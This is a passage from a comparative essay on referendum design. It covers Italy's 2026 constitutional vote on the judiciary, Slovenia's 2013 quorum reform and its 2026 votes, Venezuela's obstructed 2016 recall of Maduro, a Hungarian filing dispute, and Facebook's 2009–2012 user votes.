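Constitutional referendums have no quorum, so both sides have a reason to mobilise voters. Turnout was above half in all four constitutional votes after 2001, and voters rejected governments' amendments in 2006, 2016 and 2026. These votes also concerned more prominent subjects than most repeal questions, so the lack of a quorum cannot fully explain the turnout.

### March 2026: the government's date and the citizens' question

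In October 2025, parliament passed an amendment on the judiciary that Meloni's government had proposed. It would have separated the careers of judges and prosecutors and replaced the council that governs them with two councils, whose members would be chosen by lot. A new court would have taken over disciplinary cases. Critics feared that the amendment would weaken the judiciary's independence from politicians, while supporters said it would make judges more impartial and reduce the power of factions among them.

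Within eight days of the amendment's publication on 30 October, four groups of deputies and senators had requested a referendum. The Court of Cassation's office admitted their requests on 18 November. A month later, 15 citizens who opposed the reform began collecting signatures for their own request. Di Florio (2026), one of the 15, explains in *Cronaca di un referendum. Quando 15 cittadini decidono di difendere la Costituzione* that they wanted a clearer question and more time to explain a technical reform.

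The dispute over the date arose from two deadlines. The constitution gives citizens three months to request a vote, a period that ended on 30 January. The 1970 law requires the government to call the vote within 60 days of the court office's decision to admit a request. According to Di Florio, governments since 2001 had waited for the three months to end. Meloni's cabinet did not, and on 13 January the president signed a decree setting the vote for 22 and 23 March.

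The 15 sued, and on 28 January an administrative court in Rome upheld the decree, Prima Pagina News reported. The judges found that the earlier practice did not override the 60-day limit. They also suggested that the citizens had little to gain from a second request, since a referendum was already due to take place.

The Court of Cassation's office took a different view on 6 February, when it admitted the request from 546,343 voters. Giustizia Insieme's *L'Ufficio Centrale del Referendum ammette la richiesta di referendum dei 500.000* (2026) sets out the principle that an ordinary law cannot narrow each group's constitutional right to request a vote. If one group's request ended the others' right to make their own, members of parliament, who need only a few dozen signatures, could always file first.

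The office also rewrote the question to list the seven articles of the constitution that the law would change. The first version had given only the law's title. The judges had an interest in the matter, because the reform would have changed how their profession is governed. But the 1970 law requires a question on a constitutional revision to name the articles, so the rewrite is weak evidence of bias.

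The government accepted the new wording but kept the date. The law requires at least 50 days between the decree and the vote, and only 43 remained, so the cabinet called the new decree a "clarification" of the old one. Issuing a fresh decree on the same day would have allowed a vote on 29 March, only a week later, but the government would have had to admit that it had called the first vote too soon. Even if it had waited for the petition, it could have chosen any suitable Sunday from then until mid-June.

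Turnout was 55.7%, and 53.2% voted against the reform. The government lost even though it had proposed the text and chosen the date. Article 138 sets no minimum turnout, so a boycott by either side could not have voided the result.

The 2026 result also shows that a boycotted vote is a poor measure of public opinion. In 2022, a repeal question on separating the functions of judges and prosecutors won 73.3% of the votes on a turnout of 20.5%. The 2026 reform went further, so the two votes are not strictly comparable, but the 2022 figure would have been a very poor guide to the 2026 result.

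Although a referendum was already certain, the petition gave the 15 a new wording and entitled their committee to broadcasting time, poster space and one euro per valid signature, up to €500,000. This money is meant to help groups without rich backers, but the state pays it only after the campaign and may not pay it at all. In September, Marra (2026) reported in *Referendum Giustizia, il Comitato dei Quindici ora fa causa al governo* that the committee was suing the government for the full amount.

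### Online signatures and the case for a new bargain

The 15 collected most of their signatures online. Promoters used to need stalls and an official to certify each signature. A 2021 law allowed people to sign with a digital identity, and that September a petition to decriminalise growing cannabis gathered over 330,000 signatures in three days. The Constitutional Court rejected the question the following year, partly because it also covered plants used to make hard drugs.

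The state opened its own free platform in July 2024, which checks each signatory's identity against the national population register. Switzerland plans to try out this kind of safeguard. The citizenship campaign filed its question on 4 September 2024 and had 500,000 signatures by 25 September.

The threshold has also become easier to reach because the electorate has grown. The required 500,000 voters were about 1.7% of the electorate in 1948 and are just under 1% now. A request for a vote on sex education in schools passed the Court of Cassation's checks in October 2026 with over 576,000 valid signatures, according to La Tecnica della Scuola's *Educazione sessuale e affettiva a scuola, il referendum supera il primo ostacolo*. It still needs the Constitutional Court's approval.

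Citizens can therefore trigger a vote more easily than ever, but they have little chance of winning it. This wastes public money and may lead people to think referendums are pointless. Several reformers have proposed changing the signature requirement and the quorum together. If a question had 800,000 signatures, the constitutional reform that voters rejected in 2016 would have lowered the quorum to a majority of the number who voted at the last general election. Based on 2022 turnout, that would be about 30% of the electorate, close to the turnout in the 2025 votes. Voters had to accept or reject the reform as a whole, and most of the argument was about the Senate, so its defeat is weak evidence of what they thought about the quorum change.

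In 2019 the Chamber of Deputies approved a different solution, a bill to replace the turnout quorum with a requirement that yes votes come from at least a quarter of the electorate. The Senate never finished work on it. The bill would deal with boycotts better, because people who want to keep a law would have to vote to keep it. Combined with a higher signature threshold, it would also limit the number of questions that only a small group cares about.

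After the 2025 votes, some politicians in the governing coalition called for raising the number of signatures required, while campaigners called for an end to the quorum. Either change alone would favor the side that proposed it, so a deal would have to include both. The deal would also need a constitutional amendment, which the parties that benefit from boycotts could block in parliament. Citizens cannot repeal the quorum themselves, because Article 75 referendums apply to ordinary laws, not the constitution.

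## Slovenia in 2026: government-called and citizen-forced votes on the same day

Some Italian reformers want to replace Italy's turnout quorum with a requirement that the winning side include a minimum share of the electorate. Slovenia has used such a rule since 2013 for binding votes that opponents of a new law can force. The parliamentary majority can also call advisory votes on subjects it chooses. On 11 October 2026, Slovenes voted in both kinds of referendum. They narrowly rejected a law on parliament's investigative powers that opponents of the law had forced to a vote, and answered three questions from the governing parties.

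### How citizens can stop a law

Opponents of a new law need 2,500 signatures within seven days of its passage to start the referendum process. Parliament then holds back publication, so the law cannot take effect, and the speaker gives them 35 days to collect 40,000 certified signatures, about 2.4% of the electorate. Swiss campaigners need less than 1% and have almost three times as long, although Slovenes can sign online. If the organisers succeed, parliament must call a referendum on the whole law. Unlike Italians, Slovenes cannot vote to strike out single articles.

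The law is rejected if most of the valid votes are against it and those votes come from at least a fifth of all registered voters, currently about 340,000 people. Unlike in Italy, supporters of a law gain nothing by staying at home, but low turnout can still allow it to pass. In June 2014 most of those who voted opposed a law on access to communist-era archives, but turnout was under 12%, so the law took effect.

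GOV.SI's *Referendum, popular initiative and the European Citizens’ Initiative* lists four groups of laws on which the constitution forbids a referendum:

- urgent measures for defence, security or recovery from natural disasters
- taxes, customs duties and other compulsory charges, and the law that implements the state budget
- the ratification of treaties
- the removal of something unconstitutional from existing law

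If the majority in parliament thinks a law belongs to one of these groups, it can refuse to call the vote. The organisers can then go to the Constitutional Court, which makes the final decision.

Citizens can only block laws this way. They can propose laws with 5,000 signatures and constitutional amendments with 30,000, but parliament decides what happens to these proposals.

Parliament can call a consultative referendum on any matter within its powers that is of wider importance to the public. It writes the question and is not bound by the result. Kambič (2016), in *Constitutional Democracy in Slovenia Between the Scylla and Charybdis*, noted that parliament had respected every result up to then.

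### The 2013 reform

Before 2013, a third of the 90 deputies could also demand a binding referendum on a law, as could the National Council, an upper chamber that represents local and economic interests. The parliamentary majority could call one on its own initiative. A simple majority of votes decided the result regardless of turnout, and the constitution did not exclude any subject.

Kambič counts 17 referendums on laws under these rules. Deputies forced eight, voters seven and the National Council one, and all three groups requested the remaining one. Critics complained that opposition parties were using referendums to continue disputes they had lost in parliament. These complaints grew during the economic crisis, when governments wanted to pass unpopular savings measures and reforms. In 2011 voters rejected a pension reform.

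Under the old system, the Constitutional Court also had no list of excluded subjects to apply, so it had the very open-ended task of judging whether rejecting a particular law would have unconstitutional consequences. It examined 19 requests and stopped 12. A written list is more predictable, though Kambič thinks some of the criticism was unjustified and that any limits should be as narrow as possible.

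The parties argued mainly about the quorum and which laws to exclude from referendums. The Slovenia Times' *Agreement on Changes to Referendum Rules* describes an early deal that would have required 35% turnout. The constitutional lawyers who drafted the final text instead proposed rejecting a law only if a quarter of all registered voters opposed it. Deputies lowered this to a fifth, against the advice of at least one of the drafters. According to The Slovenia Times' *Parliament Backs Changes to Referendum Legislation*, the Social Democrat Janko Veber wanted to exclude only financial laws whose rejection would directly threaten the country's stability. He did not get enough support, so the exclusion covers tax laws in general.

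Parliament adopted the amendment by 86 votes to 1 on 24 May 2013 (STA's *Parliament Tightens Referendum Rules with Constitutional Amendment*). Thirty deputies can still demand a referendum on a constitutional amendment, but with only one vote against, there was no chance of that. Citizens have no such right, so they could not force a vote on parliament's decision to restrict their veto over its laws.

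The majority did give up its own power to call binding votes on laws, and it left the signature requirement at 40,000. The reform hasn't stopped parties from forcing referendums. The parties that now govern forced several votes in 2022, when they were in opposition, and today's opposition did the same in 2026. Parties now have to persuade 40,000 people to sign, which is harder than getting 30 deputies to agree but well within reach of a large party.

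### Assisted dying: a yes in principle, then a no to the law

On 9 June 2024, the day of the European elections, parliament asked voters whether they favoured adopting a law to regulate the right to assistance in dying. Of those who answered, 54.9% said yes. Parliament passed the law in 2025, and voters rejected it that November.

Turnout was about 41% both times. Votes in favour fell from 378,917 to 323,047, while votes against rose from 311,429 to 370,802.

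The government may have obtained a flattering answer partly by asking a vague question, but the figures can't establish this. Some people probably supported assisted dying in principle but disliked the safeguards in this particular law. Others may have changed their minds during a campaign devoted solely to the issue. Similar turnout does not mean that the same people voted, since the first vote included people who had come for the European elections.

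The two votes show that a government cannot safely assume that voters who approve an idea will also approve the law it later writes. The citizen-initiated referendum let voters judge the law itself, which did not yet exist at the time of the consultative vote.

The quorum chosen in 2013 decided the outcome. Opponents of the law who voted made up 21.9% of the electorate, so the law would have survived under the drafters' original threshold of a quarter. Under the 35% turnout rule in the earlier deal, its supporters could have saved it by staying at home.

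### 11 October 2026

The law on parliamentary inquiries concerned parliament's own power, so the majority that passed it had a stake in the matter. Under the existing rules, people whom parliament wants to investigate can go to the Constitutional Court before the inquiry starts. The campaign group Danes je nov dan warned on its website, *Moč ljudem*, that the new law would remove this option. A committee could examine the bank, tax and communications records of people under investigation, who could go to court only after it had published its report, perhaps years later. Majovski (2026), in *Zakon o parlamentarni preiskavi padel na referendumu*, also wrote that the coalition wanted to abolish many existing safeguards.

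The opposition forced a vote by submitting 44,619 certified signatures. Deputies from Prime Minister Janez Janša's coalition and a smaller party, Resnica, then proposed three consultative questions, which parliament put on the ballot for the same day. The election commission's final count, in Primorske novice's *Tudi po današnji posodobitvi izidi referendumov nespremenjeni* (2026), was as follows:

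| Proposal | Who triggered the vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law on parliamentary inquiries (binding) | Citizens | 449,814 (48.64%) | 474,898 (51.36%) |
| Abolish the compulsory fee for public broadcasting | Parliament's majority | 462,088 (49.85%) | 464,947 (50.15%) |
| Make cash welfare conditional on community work | Parliament's majority | 560,341 (60.48%) | 366,088 (39.52%) |
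| No local voting rights for citizens of non-EU countries | Parliament's majority | 511,577 (55.24%) | 414,591 (44.76%) |

Turnout was 54.8%. The votes against the inquiry law came from about 28% of the electorate, comfortably above the quorum.

The government's side won two of its three questions. Early counts had put it ahead on all three, but by the next morning the result on the broadcasting fee had reversed, by only 692 votes, according to Primorske novice's *Na referendumu o RTV po novem kaže na zavrnitev ukinitve rtv-prispevka* (2026). Later ballots widened the margin to 2,859. The coalition can still legally abolish the fee, but the inquiry law cannot take effect.

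All four votes took place on the same day, so differences in turnout or in the government's popularity cannot explain why the results differed. The subjects of the votes can explain it, and each side chose its own subjects. The coalition presumably asked about welfare and foreigners because it expected to win, and the opposition challenged a law it thought it could defeat. Four results are also too few to show how governments usually do in votes they call themselves.

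Voters distinguished between the questions, although Reporter's *Referendumska jesen*, published in August, had described the coming referendums as a vote of confidence in the government. The welfare proposal received about 110,000 more votes than the inquiry law, so at least 100,000 people must have backed the government on the first and opposed it on the second.

The coalition wanted to consult the public about welfare, broadcasting and foreigners, but it did not propose a vote on its own powers of investigation. Voters could decide on those powers only because the opposition had collected signatures.

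### A question about a law that had already passed

The question on foreigners was odd because parliament had already answered it on 15 June, when it passed a law ending the right of permanent residents from non-EU countries to vote in local elections. They had held that right since 2002, and nearly 104,000 of them were on the electoral register.

Cultural associations and other groups that work with migrants began a drive for a binding referendum. They filed 5,295 signatures on 22 June (Reporter's *Zbirajo se podpisi za še en referendum*), which kept the law from being published. They were due to start collecting the 40,000 signatures on 1 September.

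In July, during the parliamentary recess, the coalition and Resnica proposed a consultative vote on nearly the same question. Parliament's legal service advised against it. Consultative votes are meant to come before parliament makes its final decision, and the deputies could have called one in the spring. Žurnal24's *To je bizarno, naučimo se, kaj pomeni beseda preden!* covered the debate on 25 August, in which Andrej Kosi of Janša's party replied that parliament does not use up its powers by passing one law. He argued that it can change the rules again, so it may ask voters what they want in future.

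His argument is logically sound, but by the same reasoning parliament could hold a consultative vote on any law citizens were trying to challenge. Reporter wrote that the deputies expected the signature drive to fail, mainly because voters would already be deciding the matter in the consultative referendum.

The organisers dropped their initiative on 30 August, two days before they could start collecting signatures. They said they did not want to fight two campaigns on almost the same question, or to join an argument about whether Slovenia had too many foreigners (Mladina's *Pobudniki referenduma glede lokalnih volitev napovedali umik pobude* (2026)). They still opposed the law and preferred to challenge it in court.

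The consultative vote did not legally prevent them from continuing, and they had another reason to stop. While their drive was pending, the law remained unpublished and opposition deputies could not ask the Constitutional Court to review it. On 4 September, 40 deputies asked the Court to review the law and to suspend it before the local elections in November. The consultative vote clearly contributed to the withdrawal, but it is hard to say how much.

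The law ending foreigners' voting rights would probably have survived a binding referendum too. If everyone had voted the same way, the 414,591 votes against it would have met the quorum but been outnumbered by the votes in favour. A campaign about a binding decision could have gone differently, though. The foreigners could not have voted in either kind of referendum, just as Swiss women could not vote in the 1959 referendum on women's suffrage.

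### Taxes as a shield

The most direct attempt to stop a referendum concerned the "intervention law", which parliament passed on 11 May, before the new government took office. The law would have lowered VAT on basic foods and some energy, capped the social contributions of high earners, eased the tax treatment of small businesses, and changed parts of the health and pension systems.

Trade unions objected that this would weaken the welfare state. They collected more than 47,000 signatures in three days, nearly 19 times what they needed to start the process. These first signatures were uncertified, so they did not count towards the 40,000.

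At the end of May, parliament declared a referendum on the law inadmissible. The majority argued that more than half of the law's articles dealt with taxes or other compulsory charges, and the constitution does not allow referendums on tax laws.

The Constitutional Court overturned this decision on 3 August by seven votes to one, according to Mladina's *Ustavno sodišče dopustilo referendum o interventnem zakonu* (2026). Primorske novice's *Referendumu o interventnem zakonu zelena luč ustavnega sodišča* (2026) reports that the judges did not dispute that voters may not decide on taxes. They held, however, that a law containing both tax rules and other rules is not, as a whole, a tax law within the meaning of the constitution if the other rules make up more than a minimal part of it and deal with important questions.

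Counting articles was therefore not enough. Under a simple count, a law with forty technical clauses on tax and two that reorganised the health service would be exempt from a referendum. The court also considers what the other clauses do.

The judges criticised parliament for changing several areas of law in a single act. They accepted that parliament normally decides for itself whether to do this, but said it should be an exception and needs a specific justification. The practice could be unconstitutional if it endangered citizens' right to a referendum on subjects that are open to one. Parliament had received a warning about this law and could easily have split it.

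The dissenting judge, Marko Starman, thought the way parliament arranges its laws should neither widen nor narrow the ban on tax referendums. In his view, the court should first have identified the provisions covered by the ban, and only then considered what that meant for the law as a whole. If voters reject a law, Slovenia's referendum act bars parliament for a year from passing one that substantially contradicts their decision. Starman argued that this limit could not apply to the tax provisions, because voters have no power to bind parliament on them.

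His second point is strong. Slovenes can vote only on a whole law, so the ruling let them reject VAT cuts that they could not have challenged separately. But it would have been worse to let a majority protect any reform by adding enough tax clauses, because it could then decide which of its laws the public was allowed to challenge. Under the court's approach, a majority that wants to keep tax changes out of a referendum can put them in a separate law.

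The outcome depended on the judges' willingness to rule against the parliamentary majority. Parliament elects them on the president's proposal, but for a single nine-year term, so a new coalition faces a court that earlier parliaments largely chose. Judges loyal to the government could have accepted the count of articles, and the unions would have had no further remedy.

The coalition also had less to gain from stalling because the law was on hold throughout the dispute, unlike the Lisbon Treaty in Denmark. The refusal to call a vote delayed the unions by two months, but it also delayed the coalition's own law.

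The unions collected the 40,000 certified signatures between 1 September and 5 October. Parliament set the vote for 6 December, although Reporter had pointed out that holding it with the second round of the local elections, planned for 29 November, could save money. The previous government had also chosen a separate Sunday for the 2022 referendums. A separate date may reduce turnout and so make the quorum harder to reach, but that didn't help the coalition this time.

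With nearly all ballots counted, just under 59% had voted against the law on a turnout of 48.76% (Primorski dnevnik's *Zavrnjen ključni zakon slovenske vlade*, 2026). Opponents had at least 421,665 votes with a tenth of the ballots still to count, above the quorum of 339,525 (Mladina's *Volivci zavrnili interventni zakon!*, 2026).

Branimir Štrukelj, the union leader who headed the petition, said he expected the government to respect the result and not try to bring the measures back. Janša said the result had tied the government's hands on some measures against rising prices. How far it has done so depends partly on whether Starman is right. If he is, parliament could immediately pass the VAT cuts again as a separate law, and nobody could demand a referendum on them.

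## Venezuela in 2016: a citizen trigger stopped by the body that counted the signatures

In 2016, opponents of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, sought a recall referendum, in which voters decide whether to remove an elected official before the term ends. They collected far more signatures than the first stage required, but the vote never took place. They had no court like the one Slovenia's unions could appeal to, which was willing to overrule parliament's refusal to call a vote on the intervention law.

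### Article 72

Supporters of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor, drafted the recall rules, as LatinNews' *The recall referendum* points out. Article 72 of the 1999 constitution covers every elected office, including the presidency:

- Once half the term has passed, 20% of registered voters in the official's constituency can demand a vote. For a president, the constituency is the whole country.
- The official loses office if at least as many people vote for removal as voted for the official in the election, and at least 25% of registered voters take part.
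- Citizens can make only one request in each term.

The article contains no rules for collecting or checking signatures. Parliament never passed a law on this, so the National Electoral Council, which runs Venezuela's elections, wrote the rules. The Supreme Tribunal, the country's highest court, had ruled in June 2002 that the council could not add conditions missing from the constitution, but the council later added several.

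### The 2004 recall vote

In September 2003 the council rejected a first petition against Chávez. It then required people to sign its own forms at set places on a few set days. Chávez's opponents started again and submitted 3,467,050 signatures. According to *Nuevo secuestro del derecho del pueblo a la realización del referendo revocatorio* (Brewer-Carías, 2016), the council decided only afterwards that signatories should have filled in their details in their own handwriting, and it objected to about 876,000 signatures. One chamber of the Supreme Tribunal annulled this decision, and another overruled the first. Enough people confirmed their signatures for the vote to go ahead in August 2004.

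Chávez won with 59%, but 3,989,008 people voted to remove him, more than the 3,757,774 who had elected him in 2000. On a literal reading of Article 72, he had therefore lost his office. The council's 2003 rules had added the condition that votes for removal must not be fewer than votes against, and the Tribunal had endorsed it. Brewer-Carías calls this a fraud on the popular will. The condition is sensible, because without it a minority could remove a president whom most voters wanted to keep. But the council had changed what counted as winning, which the 2002 ruling did not allow.

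### From March to October 2016

By 2016 the council's rules included a preliminary round. Before organisers could start collecting the 20%, they had to show that 1% of voters supported them, first on paper and then in person with a fingerprint check. Hernández (2017), in *La violación del derecho al referendo revocatorio presidencial en Venezuela*, argues that this round was unconstitutional. The opposition coalition, the MUD, accepted the round and asked for the official form on 9 March. The council took 48 days to provide it.

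The MUD then collected its signatures in less than a week. The council announced an audit, which its rules did not mention, and let signers ask to have their names removed. El Venezolano Houston reported the results, which the council's president later announced. The figure for the requirement comes from Havana Times.

| Preliminary round | Number |
|---|---|
| Signatures required (1% of voters) | 195,721 |
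| Entries the council processed | 1,957,779 |
| Entries it rejected | 605,727 |
| Entries it accepted | 1,352,052 |
| People who then confirmed in person | 399,412 |

Signers confirmed their signatures between 20 and 24 June, 42 days later than the council's own rules required. Most of those eligible did not confirm. Henrique Capriles, an opposition leader, said many stayed away because the campaign had reached its target in the first days, so the low turnout is poor evidence that people had changed their minds.

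In September the council set the terms for collecting the 20%, about 3.9 million people. Signing would run for three days, 26 to 28 October, for seven hours a day. Caracas Chronicles (2016), an opposition-leaning site, reported that the council would open 1,355 of the country's 14,515 voting centres and supply 5,392 fingerprint machines. Each machine would have had to process one person every 104 seconds for all 21 hours. This was perhaps possible in theory, but only if the machines never failed and voters arrived at an even rate everywhere.

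The council also wanted the 20% threshold met in every state. On 17 October the Supreme Tribunal's Electoral Chamber ruled that the petition would fail if it fell short in any single state or in the capital district, however many people signed nationally. This was much stricter than Switzerland's double majority. Article 72 mentions only the official's constituency, and Brewer-Carías found no reasoning in the judgment that could support the change.

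Three days later, at almost the same hour, criminal courts in five states annulled the preliminary round within their territories. That afternoon the council suspended the collection "until there is a new judicial order", as quoted by Venezuela Blog, and never resumed it.

### Why the date mattered

Under the Venezuelan constitution, a new election follows only if the president leaves office in the first four years of the six-year term. After that, the vice-president serves out the term. Maduro's term counted from 10 January 2013, so if he had lost a recall referendum after 10 January 2017, the presidency would have passed to a vice-president he had appointed.

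The council could therefore protect the government without rejecting the petition. In August its president, Tibisay Lucena, ruled out a vote in 2016, and under the September timetable the vote would have taken place around the middle of February 2017. The late form and the late confirmation had together delayed the campaign by 90 days. Without those delays, the same timetable would have put the vote in mid-November, early enough for a successful recall to trigger an election.

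On 9 January 2017, the day before the cut-off, the opposition-controlled National Assembly met to debate whether Maduro had abandoned his office. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) describes this as a final attempt to revive the effort to remove him.

### The fraud allegations

The government said it was stopping a fraud. Jorge Rodríguez, whom Maduro had chosen to monitor the recall campaign, cited 10,995 signatures from dead people, about 3,000 from minors and 1,333 from people who had lost their political rights. Diosdado Cabello, another leader of the governing party, said the opposition's leaders would have to answer to the courts.

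If these figures were right, they would justify an investigation and perhaps some prosecutions, but the entries in question made up less than 1% of the total, and the council had already rejected them. Nearly 400,000 people had since confirmed their support with a fingerprint, twice the number required. The journalist Eugenio Martínez reported that 97% of the supposed dead signatories resulted from the council's own transcription errors. According to AS/COA's *Venezuela Update*, the governors who had asked the courts to intervene belonged to the ruling party and presented no public evidence.

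It is also doubtful that the council had to obey. WOLA, a Washington research and advocacy group, said these lower courts had no authority over it. The council said it was respecting the constitution by following court orders. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR) thought the simultaneous rulings and the council's almost immediate compliance suggested a coordinated plan. The timing is strong circumstantial evidence of coordination, though it doesn't prove who gave the instructions.

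### Who chose the council

On paper, Venezuela's rules protect the council's independence well. Its five members must have no party ties. Civil society groups nominate three, university faculties of law and politics nominate one, and a group of state watchdogs that includes the ombudsman nominates the fifth. The National Assembly then appoints them for seven years by a two-thirds majority.

But the governing party did not have two-thirds of the Assembly in December 2014, when three council seats were due to be filled, and it could not agree with the opposition on names. The Supreme Tribunal made the appointments instead. In 2016 only one of the council's five members was close to the opposition. Human Rights Watch (2016) concluded that the council's pro-government membership had compromised its impartiality.

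A two-thirds rule forces a government to bargain only if it loses something when talks fail. In Venezuela, when talks deadlocked, the decision went to a court the government could rely on, so the government had little reason to compromise.

### Reprisals against people who signed

In 2016 the council put the list of signatories online, ostensibly to verify their identities at the next stage. Venezuelans had good reason to fear this. During the earlier campaign against him, Chávez had asked the electoral authorities to give the signatories' names to Luis Tascón, an allied member of parliament, and the list appeared online. Human Rights Watch reported that signatories were then denied some government jobs and services.

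Three employees of a state body lost their jobs after signing that petition. A fourth, dismissed on the same day, got his job back after claiming that somebody else had used his identity card and promising to retract his signature. None of the other three's complaints inside Venezuela succeeded, according to Human Rights Watch (2017). Their case reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights only in March 2016. The court eventually found that Venezuela had violated their rights to political participation and free expression, according to ESCR-Net.

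By then, public employees were again losing their jobs after signing a recall petition. Human Rights Watch documented the dismissal of 16 permanent employees of the tax and customs agency who had signed against Maduro. It saw 14 of the dismissal letters, which all had the same text, gave no reason and were dated on or around 20 June, when the confirmation of signatures began. One woman with 23 years' service said her supervisor had told her, "This is a second Tascón list."

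The government denied punishing anyone for signing. But in August, Rodríguez said that five ministries had received lists of managers who had signed and had 48 hours to move them. Knipselkrant Curaçao quotes his argument that opponents of Maduro's revolution could not hold management positions. The tax agency had dismissed career staff, some with excellent evaluations, and not just people in the senior political posts where a government can reasonably want loyalty.

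A secret ballot would have protected voters in the referendum itself, but to trigger it they had to give the state their names. Nobody knows how many people decided not to sign for that reason.

### Hungary: a race to the stamping machine

Hungarian citizens can force a referendum with 200,000 signatures, which they have 120 days to collect. The National Election Commission must first approve their question. In early 2016, whoever filed a question first could also block all others on the same subject while it was pending.

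István Nyakó, a Socialist politician, wanted a vote on repealing a law that closed most shops on Sundays. A poll the previous December had found 68% of Hungarians against the ban, according to bne IntelliNews' *Referendum on Sunday shopping ban given green light by Hungary's top court* (2016). On 23 February he went to the National Election Office to file his question and found a group of large men in the foyer. They said they had come to file questions too, but they never did. The security camera recorded a man stepping into Nyakó's path as he headed for the machine that time-stamped submissions. A woman had come with a rival question supporting the ban, and her companion reached the machine first.

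The commission agreed that the men had abused the procedure, but it still approved the rival question and rejected Nyakó's. On 3 March the supreme court, the Kúria (2016), found that the men had obstructed him and indirectly helped his rival. It found no proof that she had acted with them, and it left the order of the two questions to a separate case.

The Kúria decided that case in Nyakó's favour on 6 April. As Sasvári explains in a doctoral dissertation, the machine's priority rested on an internal instruction, and the judges held that a fundamental right could not depend on it. They relied instead on the signed receipts, which showed that Nyakó had handed over his papers at 11:41 and his rival at 11:53. They also approved his question themselves, although the commission had never examined its content.

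Parliament repealed the Sunday ban later that month, before he could collect the 200,000 signatures. Like the Italian union that challenged work vouchers, he got the repeal without a referendum. Parliament also changed the filing rule. A question now blocks competing questions only after the commission has confirmed its 200,000 signatures or, if it came from the president or government, once parliament has ordered a vote on it.

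The Kúria's independence and its power to replace the commission's decision with its own both made a difference here. But shop opening hours mattered far less to Hungary's government than Maduro's office did to Venezuela's, so the case is a fairly easy test of a court.

### Making validation harder to obstruct

A citizen trigger is only as independent as the body that validates it. Several features would have made obstruction harder in Venezuela, though most of them work only in combination:

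- Fixed deadlines. The council already had some and missed them without penalty. Hungary's referendum law, the National Assembly's *Act CCXXXVIII of 2013 on Initiating Referendums, the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2013), gives the commission 30 days to decide on a question and election officials 60 days to check the signatures.
- Automatic approval if the gatekeeper stays silent. This would make a missed deadline costly to the authority instead of the campaign. An occasional bad petition might get through, but voters could still reject it. A hostile gatekeeper could also avoid the rule by issuing a refusal in time, so campaigners would still need a way to appeal.
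- Appeal to a court outside the authority's control, with the power to approve the petition itself. In Italy and Slovenia, independent courts have the last word, whereas Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal added to the obstacles.
- Secrecy for signatories. The Hungarian law lets only the election bodies and the Kúria check the personal details, and requires officials to destroy the sheets within 45 days of the count. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to detect forged names, but voters could have a private way to check whether somebody had signed for them.

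The vice-presidential rule needs a separate remedy. If the date of the petition had determined whether an election followed, the council would have gained much less by delaying.

The rules for collecting signatures should also be in a law that the body that counts them cannot change. In January 2022 the council gave organisers of another recall campaign against Maduro 12 hours to collect about four million signatures. They fell short, and because Article 72 allows only one request per term, they could not try again before the next election.

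## Facebook, 2009 to 2012: user votes triggered by comments

Facebook's users could force a vote on the company's rules by posting just over 7,000 comments, and they did so twice in 2012. Unlike Venezuela's electoral council, Facebook let the votes go ahead, and an outside auditor checked the results. Large majorities rejected the company's proposals, but Facebook adopted them anyway, including one that abolished user votes.

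### From protest to a right to vote

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service, and the new terms seemed to let it use people's content even after they deleted their accounts. It announced the change on a company blog but did not notify users individually. According to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, 150,000 people joined a protest group on the site. Facebook restored the old terms within days.

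On 26 February Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment and vote on its governing documents, starting with a set of principles and a Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, which would replace the terms of use. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that companies like his needed "new models of governance". The company would still make decisions about products.

VentureBeat published the draft Statement, which set out the procedure for later changes:

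1. Facebook announces a change and lets users comment. It gives at least seven days' notice, or three if the change concerns payments, developers or advertisers.
2. If more than 7,000 users comment, Facebook holds a vote and provides the alternatives.
3. The result binds Facebook if more than 30% of all active registered users vote. Otherwise it is advisory.
4. Facebook can make changes for "legal or administrative reasons" without inviting comments, and so without a vote.

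Facebook counted people as active if they had visited the site in the past 30 days. The draft did not specify a voting period, but each of the three votes lasted about a week.

A Facebook spokesman told the Chicago Tribune that the quorum would prevent "a vocal minority" from deciding issues. This was a fair concern, since 7,000 people were only one in 25,000 of the 175 million active users at the time. But Wong (2009), in *Digital Life*, calculated that a binding vote would need 52.5 million people, and thought Facebook seemed to be making sure it would never have to carry out its users' wishes.

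### The three votes

| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users | 200 million | 900 million | 1.01 billion |
| Votes needed for a binding result | 60 million | 270 million | 303 million |
| Votes cast | About 650,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Share of the quorum reached | 1.1% | 0.13% | 0.22% |
| For Facebook's proposal | 74.3% | 13.1% | 11.9% |
| What Facebook did | Adopted it | Adopted it | Adopted it |

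Facebook's first vote was a top-down referendum because the company called it without waiting for 7,000 comments. Users could choose between the old terms and the new documents, which the company had revised after a month of comments. Turnout fell far short of the 30% threshold, but Facebook said it would treat the result as valid this time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009).

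The company therefore waived its quorum in the only vote it won. The waiver made no practical difference, because the company could also have adopted the documents if the result had been advisory. Its general counsel, Ted Ullyot, said it would consider a lower threshold for future votes (Ortutay 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*), but the threshold was still 30% three years later.

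The second vote grew out of a dispute in Europe. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had complained about Facebook to the Irish data protection commissioner, who oversaw the company's business outside the United States and Canada. The commissioner's office audited Facebook and asked it to explain in more detail how it used data. When Facebook published a revised policy in May 2012, Schrems's group, Europe v Facebook, urged people to comment on it.

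The campaign produced 47,824 comments, according to Out-Law News' *Facebook users may get to vote on company's data use policy*. Many called for a vote on the group's own demands, such as requiring Facebook to get users' agreement before each use of their data. The campaigners forced a vote, but Facebook had the power to draw up the alternatives and offered only its existing documents and its proposed ones.

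There was a reasonable case for adopting the new policy despite the result. The Irish deputy commissioner said his office was satisfied with it, so a binding vote would have kept the old documents, which a regulator wanted improved. David Jacobs, a lawyer at EPIC, disagreed. He argued that American law mainly stops companies from departing from what they tell users, so a more explicit policy could make bad practices harder to challenge (Computerwoche's *User vote on Facebook privacy policies hasn't stemmed criticism*).

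### How the quorum grew

A 30% quorum requires more votes as a site's membership grows. Between April 2009 and December 2012, Facebook's active users increased fivefold, but the number of votes cast rose by only about 3%.

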